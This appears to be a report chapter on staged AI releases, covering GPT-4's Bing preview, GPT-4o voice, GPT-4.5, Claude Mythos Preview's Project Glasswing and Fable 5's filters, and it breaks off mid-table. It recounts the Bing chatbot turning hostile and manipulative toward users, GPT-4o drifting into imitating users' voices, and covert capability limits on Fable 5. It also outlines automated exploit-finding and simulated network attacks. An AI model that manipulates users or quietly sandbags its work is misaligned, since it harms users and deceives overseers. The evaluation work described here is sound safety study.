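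Some customers want open weights mainly because their release can't be reversed. In June 2026, the United States temporarily restricted access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave European companies that depended on them a reason to want a model no government could switch off. Mistral advertises that nobody can centrally cut off access to open weights, according to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*. The same article quotes Rafe Pilling, a threat analyst at the security company Sophos, who argues that advanced models need monitoring and controls wherever they come from. If Mistral kept the power to cut off criminals, it couldn't guarantee other customers that they would never lose access.

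Regulation could add a condition that the developer did not choose. The European Union exempts freely licensed models from some duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Mistral does not say in its documents which category Large 4 falls into, as news.at notes.

### Keeping the weights secure before the last stage

A staged release that ends in a download requires that nobody outside the developer can copy the weights before then. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the weights on servers the developer controls and let partners test the model there. Partners who need to study the effects of fine-tuning can do so there too.

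Sending the files to partners makes secrecy much harder to maintain. If each of $n$ recipients has an independent probability $p$ of leaking the weights, the probability that at least one does so is

$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each of 20 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the risk of at least one leak is about 2%. With 1,000 recipients, it is about 63%, even though each one is just as trustworthy. The real chances vary and are unknown, but a programme like Meta's needs almost perfectly trustworthy recipients once it becomes large.

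An employee or an intruder could still steal files that are kept in-house. Security has to match the skill of the likely thieves, and a model that is good at breaking into computers will attract more skilled ones than an image generator will. An early theft could also be worse than the planned release, because the stolen copy may lack safety training that the developer meant to add before publication.

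Delayed release needs the same protection. OpenAI's extra weeks of testing in 2025 would have been much less useful if someone had copied gpt-oss in July. But a delay avoids distributing the files to outside testers. Under either plan, a developer that wants its safety tests to affect an open-weight release should finish the decisive ones before it sends the first copy to anyone, even a carefully chosen recipient.

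## GPT-4, voice mode and GPT-4.5: rollouts paced by partners and servers

When a model is available only through hosted servers, the next stage of its release may have to wait for more capacity or follow the plans of a partner that owns the servers. Both constraints affected OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023, and capacity also affected the releases of GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024 and GPT-4.5 in 2025.

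### GPT-4 before its announcement

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. It spent much of the time in between testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, lists problems such as convincing but subtly false text and a greater ability to give illicit advice.

Outside specialists tested early versions of GPT-4 before its launch. Some worked on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Others looked for prejudice, verbal manipulation and help with plagiarism or crime. Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times that their alarming findings let OpenAI keep such answers out of the public version.

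GPT-4's first widely advertised stage began five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, so this was more than a delayed release with outside testing. On 7 February, Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, launched a preview of a chatbot running GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft did not confirm to users which model they were trying until the day of OpenAI's announcement, when its vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the preview in the past five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model", as GeekWire reported.

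Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft of the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model. Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to go ahead, since Google dominated search and had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before the Bing preview.

### Bing's waiting list

Microsoft admitted people to the preview from a waiting list. It offered faster access to those who made Microsoft's products the default on their PC and installed the Bing app on their phone. More than a million people joined the list within two days.

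This was a good way to win users for Microsoft's browser and search engine, but it did little for safety. Someone who has changed their default browser is no less likely to misuse a chatbot, and probably no better at finding its faults. OpenAI also ran a waiting list when it opened GPT-4 to software developers in March, but it gave priority to those who contributed good tests of the model, which helped the company and also produced safety evidence.

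The Bing preview revealed a serious fault. In long conversations, the chatbot could become hostile or declare its love for the user, and it urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) says that before the preview some testers had tried to break the system and others had looked for problems in ordinary use. But Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", as Fortune (2023) reported. Mehdi had made a similar argument for testing with the public that month. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

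On 17 February, ten days into the preview, Microsoft responded to early users' experience by limiting each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 a day. It then raised the limits in steps over the following weeks.

Microsoft's conditions for admitting more people are much less clear. Its paper describes an "incremental release strategy" intended "to mitigate emerging issues before broader release", which sounds like an evidence condition, but Microsoft published no rate of hostile replies or successful attacks that would have kept the next group out. By 16 March it had opened the chatbot to everyone, according to Fortune (2023), although it formally kept the "limited preview" label until May. Outsiders could see and test the cap on conversation length, but they could not check whether the chatbot had met a safety standard before Microsoft opened it to everyone.

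### The test in India and the joint safety board

A user in India named Gupta had complained about similar behaviour months before Roose did. The chatbot told Gupta that nobody would listen to a complaint and, when Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, called the attempt futile. Futurism's *Beta Busted* says that users testing the chatbot were posting such complaints on Microsoft's support forum by late November 2022. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not initially disclosed the Indian test or what it had learned from it. When Futurism asked, a spokesperson said that the company had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" for more than a year and had used the insights in the new Bing.

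Microsoft could have known about the chatbot's hostility before February if it had studied those complaints. Scott may still have been right that laboratory testing would not have revealed the hostility, but Microsoft's earlier test outside the laboratory had already done so.

The more serious dispute is over who had approved the Indian test. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 he had been told that Microsoft began testing in India without the board's approval, using what some OpenAI employees believed was GPT-4. He also said the board learned of the tests from reports of strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider rollout. A New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald carried both his account and a denial from Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, who said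 the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the board had approved it.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Shaw had earlier responded to Kokotajlo by denying that the tests involved OpenAI's technology, and the approval he described was for the 2023 release. If the tests did use GPT-4, his statement is not evidence that anyone had approved them.

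Other accounts support Kokotajlo. The New Yorker's investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but wanted the companies to get used to following their safety procedures before the models became more dangerous. These accounts may share some of the same sources inside OpenAI, so they may not be entirely independent.

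Microsoft's 2023 paper said that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. It listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed, but gave neither the thresholds nor the date of the review. Readers could reasonably have come away with the very different impression that the board had cleared GPT-4 before the public used it anywhere.

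OpenAI's own board of directors, which was separate from the joint safety board, was hardly better informed. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of the Indian test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, adds that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, as Piedmont Exedra reported. The joint board published nothing that would let an outsider confirm or refute that claim.

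The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* observed in 2023 that leading laboratories could mostly decide for themselves whether a system was ready for release.

### GPT-4's later stages

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who then paid $20 a month, with a cap on messages. It warned that it expected a severe shortage of capacity and would adjust the cap with demand. Developers had to join a waiting list for the API. In July, OpenAI opened the API to existing paying customers. It said it would admit new customers by the end of the month and then raise usage limits as computing power became available. Most of these were milestone conditions, which OpenAI stated openly.

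GPT-4 could also interpret images, but OpenAI staged that function separately. In March it gave image input to one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind people identify things around them. Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people tested it between March and August, and by September the group had grown to 16,000. ChatGPT users got image input only at the end of that month.

This stage was much better suited to learning about safety than Bing's waiting list. The testers needed image descriptions, so they used the function for everyday tasks and could say which mistakes mattered. An error about a medicine bottle, for example, is much more serious for someone who can't read the label. The testers also wanted to know about the people in their photographs, which raised the question of whether a model should describe or identify strangers' faces. OpenAI reported these findings when it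 widened access, but it had set no public threshold for accuracy or privacy, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a bad result would have extended the stage.

### GPT-4o's voice mode

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could process text, images and sound together, and began releasing its text and image functions. The company also demonstrated a voice mode that answered almost as fast as a person and changed its tone to suit the conversation, and promised it to some paying users within weeks.

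The Decoder reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week before the May launch. An OpenAI representative said in an article carried by the Sun Journal that the company had foreseen the tight schedule and had agreed in April to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, but it also protected the launch date, because a bad result would have changed which version people got on 13 May without making them wait.

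OpenAI was more willing to move the date for voice mode. On 25 June, it said it needed another month before starting the planned test with a small group of subscribers. It wanted to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its servers to handle millions of people in real time. It planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn if voice mode met its safety and reliability standards.

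| Date in 2024 | What OpenAI did with voice | Delay or stage | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Postponed the first test by a month | Delay | Better refusals, a better user experience and more server capacity |
| 30 July | Gave it to a small group of Plus subscribers | First stage | OpenAI's own standard for safety and reliability |
| 24 September | Began giving it to all Plus and Team subscribers outside much of Europe | Second stage, and a further delay for the excluded countries | The same standard, with findings from the first group |
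| 22 October | Opened it to Plus subscribers in the European Union and some neighbouring countries | Third stage, by location | External review, according to Altman |

Lack of server capacity, one of the reasons OpenAI gave in June, is a weak explanation for moving the first stage from June to July, because a small test does not need servers for millions of people. It better explains why most subscribers had to wait until autumn. The work on refusals, another reason OpenAI gave, could have held up either date. OpenAI did not say how much each problem contributed.

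Voice also brought risks that a text model does not have. The actress Scarlett Johansson had accused OpenAI of imitating her voice without permission, and the company had withdrawn the voice in question in May. During testing, OpenAI found that GPT-4o could occasionally begin imitating the user's voice, an ability that someone could use for fraud. OpenAI therefore limited the model to four preset voices and added a filter that stopped the output if it drifted away from them. OpenAI said more than 100 outside testers had tried the model in 45 languages.

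OpenAI published its safety report on 8 August, nine days after the first subscribers got voice mode. According to the report, the filter caught every meaningful departure from the approved voices in the company's internal tests. The report gave readers evidence, but too late for anyone to object before the first stage opened, and it included no standard for opening the second stage.

When OpenAI widened access in September, it announced better accents, five new voices and the ability to remember a user's preferences, which suggests it had spent the intervening weeks improving the product. It did not say how many people were in the first group, how often they had tried to misuse the voice mode or whether the filter had failed for any of them. OpenAI had promised in June to make the rollout depend on evidence, and it may have done so, but the public could check only that the rollout came in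 autumn as planned.

The later opening in Europe is harder to classify. Altman said some jurisdictions required additional external review, but he did not name the reviewer or the law. Some users suspected the European Union's AI Act because it restricts systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. Those restrictions did not apply until February 2025, so they can't have legally barred the release in September 2024, although OpenAI may have been preparing for them. If the European release had to satisfy a regulator or an independent assessor, it was the only step that depended on someone outside the company. No review was published, so European subscribers could not tell what had changed in the four weeks between the September and October releases.

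OpenAI also demonstrated the voice mode's video and screen-sharing functions in May but did not release them until December. A subscriber who got voice in July was in the first stage of its release while still waiting for video and screen sharing.

### GPT-4.5 and the shortage of graphics processors

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". In ChatGPT, only Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use it at first. Altman said the company had wanted to include Plus subscribers, who paid $20, but had run out of graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models. He said OpenAI would add tens of thousands of them the following week and then open the model to Plus subscribers. The Plus rollout began on 5 March.

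A provider short of chips can limit the number of users, the number of messages each may send, or both. If it admits $N$ users who each send $m$ messages a day, and its servers can handle $C$ messages a day, it needs

$$N \times m \leq C$$

Suppose the servers can handle 10 million messages a day. The provider could let 200,000 people send 50 messages each, or 10 million people send one each. OpenAI faced this choice again in March. Altman explained that giving GPT-4.5 to every Plus subscriber on the same day would have meant a very low message cap, so OpenAI spread the rollout over several days.

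GPT-4.5's price helps explain why Pro subscribers got access first. OpenAI charged API customers $75 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $150 per million output tokens. An exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost 15 cents, about 20 times as much as on GPT-4o at the time. At API prices, a $20 monthly subscription would cover about 133 such exchanges, and a $200 subscription about 1,333. OpenAI's real costs were probably lower, but a heavy user could still easily have cost it more than $20 a month.

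Safety had little to do with this order. OpenAI published its safety assessment on the first day and rated the model a "medium" risk, which its policy at the time allowed it to release. On the same day, it offered GPT-4.5 through the API to developers on every paid tier. Restricting the ChatGPT version to Pro subscribers reduced the load on OpenAI's servers, but someone with some technical skill who wanted to misuse the model could still pay for each query through the API.

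OpenAI considered the safety evidence complete by 27 February, so under the first section's formula for opening dates, the date for Plus subscribers depended on the new chips. OpenAI stated this milestone condition more plainly than any condition for GPT-4 or voice mode. Outsiders could check that Plus subscribers got access the following week as promised. They couldn't count the chips, but they had little reason to doubt the explanation, since a company gains nothing obvious by admitting that it can't serve its customers.

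That reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a company that is short of chips might prefer to give safety as the reason for a small first stage. Some people later suspected Anthropic of doing this with Claude Mythos Preview. The size of the first group doesn't show which reason is the real one, since either would lead a company to admit only a few people. Whether there are other routes to the model is more informative. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 through the API from the first day, which would have been hard to reconcile with a claim that only Pro subscribers could safely use it.

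Cost can also make a developer reverse a rollout. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove the GPT-4.5 preview from its API in July, because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower price. Customers who had built products on the preview had three months to move to another model.

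## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the same day that it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave roughly 50 organisations access to find and fix security flaws in important software. By the first section's definitions, this was a permanent restriction on Mythos Preview. It was also the first stage of release for equally capable models, because Anthropic hoped to release those widely once it had better safeguards.

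Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Testing then showed how good the model was at breaking into software, and the company decided to give it to a small number of partners for defence. Anthropic added in a footnote that this decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy therefore left Anthropic free to sell the model and set no test for ending the restriction.

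### What the model could do

A software flaw becomes much more dangerous once somebody has an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's other defences, such as the sandbox that confines any damage, so an exploit that worked in the test would not necessarily take over a real user's computer.

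To look for new flaws, the Anthropic researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in one paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code and run experiments. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

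According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run a faulty line of code in the video software FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. A normal frame has only a handful of slices, but an attacker could build one with 65,536, so that a real slice got the number 65,535. FFmpeg would then mistake an empty position for part of that slice and write data where it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

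Two other findings matter more for a release decision. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. A public release could therefore have let people carry out serious attacks that they lacked the skill to develop themselves. Anthropic also said it had not trained the model specifically for this work. The ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, so other companies could expect it in their own models.

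Outsiders could check only a few of these claims at launch, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Instead, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, which readers can use later to confirm that the document has not changed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that readers cannot tell from a hash what the document contains.

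### The UK's simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided the main independent evidence that month. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. A model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

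AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems.

The network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff or software defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

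AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, chance could fairly easily explain the rise from 3 to 6 completions of "The Last Ones", so the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is probably better evidence of improvement. The research organisation Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. If so, AISI's first result understated the capability of the model the partners were using.

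### Project Glasswing's members and terms

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. It named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for defence, on their own products or on open-source code.

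Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, directly to Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The credits would pay for about 5,000 searches as large as the one on OpenBSD, or roughly 100 for each of 50 organisations. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

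Anthropic said that before releasing models of this class to the public, it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these first on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk. As with OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 models, testing the weaker model may reveal too little about the stronger ones, because attackers have less reason to work hard at defeating the weaker model's filters.

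This was an evidence condition, but the announcement set no threshold, such as the share of attack requests that the filters had to stop. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. The safeguards also had to be precise, because defenders often make the same requests as attackers. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of this class that blocked security work with both defensive and offensive uses. Safeguards that block so much legitimate work can be strong without being precise, which may explain how the company could release the model so soon.

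### How early access was supposed to protect everyone else

Anthropic's argument for Glasswing depends on a sequence of steps:

1. A partner runs the model on important code and gets a list of possible flaws.
2. Security specialists check which ones are real and how serious they are.
3. They report the real ones privately to the people who maintain the code.
4. The maintainers write a patch and release it.
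5. Users install the patch before attackers have a model of similar ability.

If all five steps work, people who have never heard of Mythos Preview are safer, since most of them use the partners' software or software that contains the same open-source code. The flaw remains if any step fails. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, so the steps also had to be quick.

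The last step is urgent because releasing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public identifiers of known flaws and references to the code changes that fixed them, and the model wrote working exploits without further help. A skilled researcher would have needed days or weeks for each one. Once attackers have such a model, users who are slow to install a patch may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

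Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compare models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input to make it crash. Security researchers once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and to some extent they did, but defenders now rely on them to protect open-source software. The comparison supports hope for the long run more than it supports any particular release schedule. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

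### Flaws found and fixed

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but it noted that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

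The results for open-source software are more detailed and less encouraging. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and hired outside security firms to check the findings. By 22 May, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, gives totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed across all severities. The latest figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard of the reports and include flaws found by other Claude models.

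| Open-source flaws, all severities | May to June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws on Anthropic's list | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from about 6% to 12%, but the number still without a patch tripled. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not users install it, so flaws counted as patched may remain on many computers.

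Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches in May, including that many reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but an average over completed patches leaves out the flaws not yet fixed, which are likely to be the slow ones.

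Human reviewers also judged the flaws to be less serious than the model had. At launch, Anthropic said outside experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. But by 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that level of severity for 62%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the programme. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The samples differ, but together they suggest Anthropic's early totals for serious flaws were too high.

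Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. He still considers such models valuable for finding flaws, but he says Anthropic's published records do not support its totals.

These results show that Anthropic's release condition did not match its argument for restricted access. If the purpose of restricted access is to let defenders patch first, general release should depend at least partly on how much they have patched, but Anthropic made it depend on safeguards alone. Its disclosure policy normally gives maintainers 90 days to respond before it publishes a flaw. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Glasswing began, when maintainers who had received a report on the first day still had almost four weeks left. Fable 5's filters reduced the danger, but software that was still unpatched then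 depended on them for protection.

### Servers, cost, copying and publicity

Some people suspected that Anthropic had other reasons for keeping the model from the public, such as having too few servers to sell it widely or finding it too expensive to run. Either theory would explain the small number of users, but a fear of attackers would explain it equally well. The model's price is also weak evidence, since OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-4.5 and still sold it through its API.

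Anthropic gave the public no access to the model. High running costs or a shortage of computing capacity wouldn't usually require this, although a severe enough shortage could. In its announcement, Anthropic gave the risk of attacks as the reason and didn't mention a shortage. Figures for its spare capacity and expected demand in April would be much better evidence of whether there was one than the price or the number of partners.

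A third theory is that Anthropic restricted access mainly to prevent distillation, in which rivals collect a model's answers and train their own model on them. Distillation is harder when only vetted organisations have access, so Anthropic would have gained this protection whatever its motive. But if preventing distillation had been its main aim, it would have had little reason to release Fable 5 two months later, since rivals could then collect answers on everything except the blocked subjects.

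In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and that it will release the details once the disclosure period ends.

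Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and partly supports Schneier. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This could reflect a better model, but Glasswing also paid for far more searching than usual, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Of the five findings Mythos Preview gave them, only one was a genuine vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools.

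The evidence on exploits is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI also found that fewer of the model's reports were false alarms, which saves human reviewers time.

That distinction matters for the publicity theory because the restriction did not rest mainly on the claim Schneier disputes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for choosing Glasswing over a general release. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. OpenAI held back GPT-2 out of general caution, without knowing its effects, whereas Anthropic could point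 to working attacks. Anthropic surely welcomed the attention and may have exaggerated the model's lead in finding flaws, but it also had a real safety reason for the restriction.

### Organisations without access

All 11 launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic presented the programme partly as a matter of national security and wrote that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Other governments and companies could benefit from the partners' patches but could not use the model on software that only they ran. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

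Small firms had a similar problem. When Anthropic widened the programme in June, it chose organisations whose code many others depended on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it doesn't help a small hospital with a custom booking system, which no partner has a reason to scan. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The 200 or so with access in June were at most 0.1% of that number.

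Open-source maintainers had some access to the model. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and individual maintainers could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. Their larger problem was finding time to fix what the model had found, and Anthropic's help did not fit that need well. The $4 million in cash could pay people to review reports and write patches, but the $100 million in credits could be spent only on using the model. The model can draft patches, but maintainers still have to check them. A $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic set up in August also consists of credits, so it has the same limitation.

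Anthropic widened access several times, later using the successor models Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview directly |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, if they met Anthropic's security requirements | Mythos Preview directly |
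| 21 August | Business customers on Claude Enterprise plans | Code scans by Mythos 5, without direct access to the model |
| 6 October | Security professionals who applied and qualified | One of three levels of access to models including Mythos 5.1 |

The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations. Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries involved. Anthropic announced the expansion one day after disclosing its plans to go public, as 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) noted. The timing alone is poor evidence of a commercial motive, since Anthropic had already said on 22 May that it would add partners. But Anthropic had not said publicly what safety result would have stopped the expansion, so outsiders could not rule out a commercial motive.

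The August stage restricted what users received as well as who could have access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer could choose code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not give the model other instructions. A criminal could still pretend to own someone else's code and learn about its flaws, but could not use this service to request an exploit. This let Anthropic serve many more organisations without trusting each one with direct access to the model.

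OpenAI also made a restricted cyber release in April 2026. Axios describes a two-tier system in which the company vetted security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. Anthropic selected the first organisations in Glasswing, and on 9 June it still had no date for a formal programme to decide who could use its less restricted models. The two approaches became more alike in October, when Anthropic began letting security teams apply for the level of access their work required and existing Glasswing members moved into one of the new tiers.

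## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two access levels and a recall

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose filters blocked most help with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Members of Project Glasswing got Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity filters. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off both versions for everyone.

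### How the filters divide one model

Most of the difference between the two versions comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5.

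Anthropic can switch off the filters for one subject at a time. It planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. GPT-2's stages could not be this selective, because a smaller GPT-2 was worse at everything.

In this kind of staging, the public gets the model at once but gets its riskier functions later, if at all. Anthropic said at launch that it intended to widen access both by narrowing Fable's filters and by admitting more organisations to Mythos. Fable 5 was therefore a staged release for requests such as harmless biology questions blocked only because the filters are imprecise. The restriction on writing exploits was permanent, because Anthropic did not say that it would ever let the public use the model for that.

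Another classifier screened for distillation by rivals. Anthropic's safety reason was that a rival might release the copied abilities without safeguards, but the classifier also protects Anthropic's business.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and backed down by 10 June after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits are a particular problem when the stages of a release differ in their safeguards. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or the developer has limited it, and outside testers may underestimate what the model can do.

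### Why Anthropic considered a public release safe

Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to sell the model widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model beat competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. On safety, Anthropic argued that Fable's filters removed the model's dangerous abilities and would be slow and expensive to get around.

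Anthropic considered the model dangerous because it could explore a network and move between machines as well as write exploits. Anthropic therefore designed the filters to cover offensive cyber work in general and had them tested for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests.

| Test before launch | Result | What it leaves open |
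|---|---|---|
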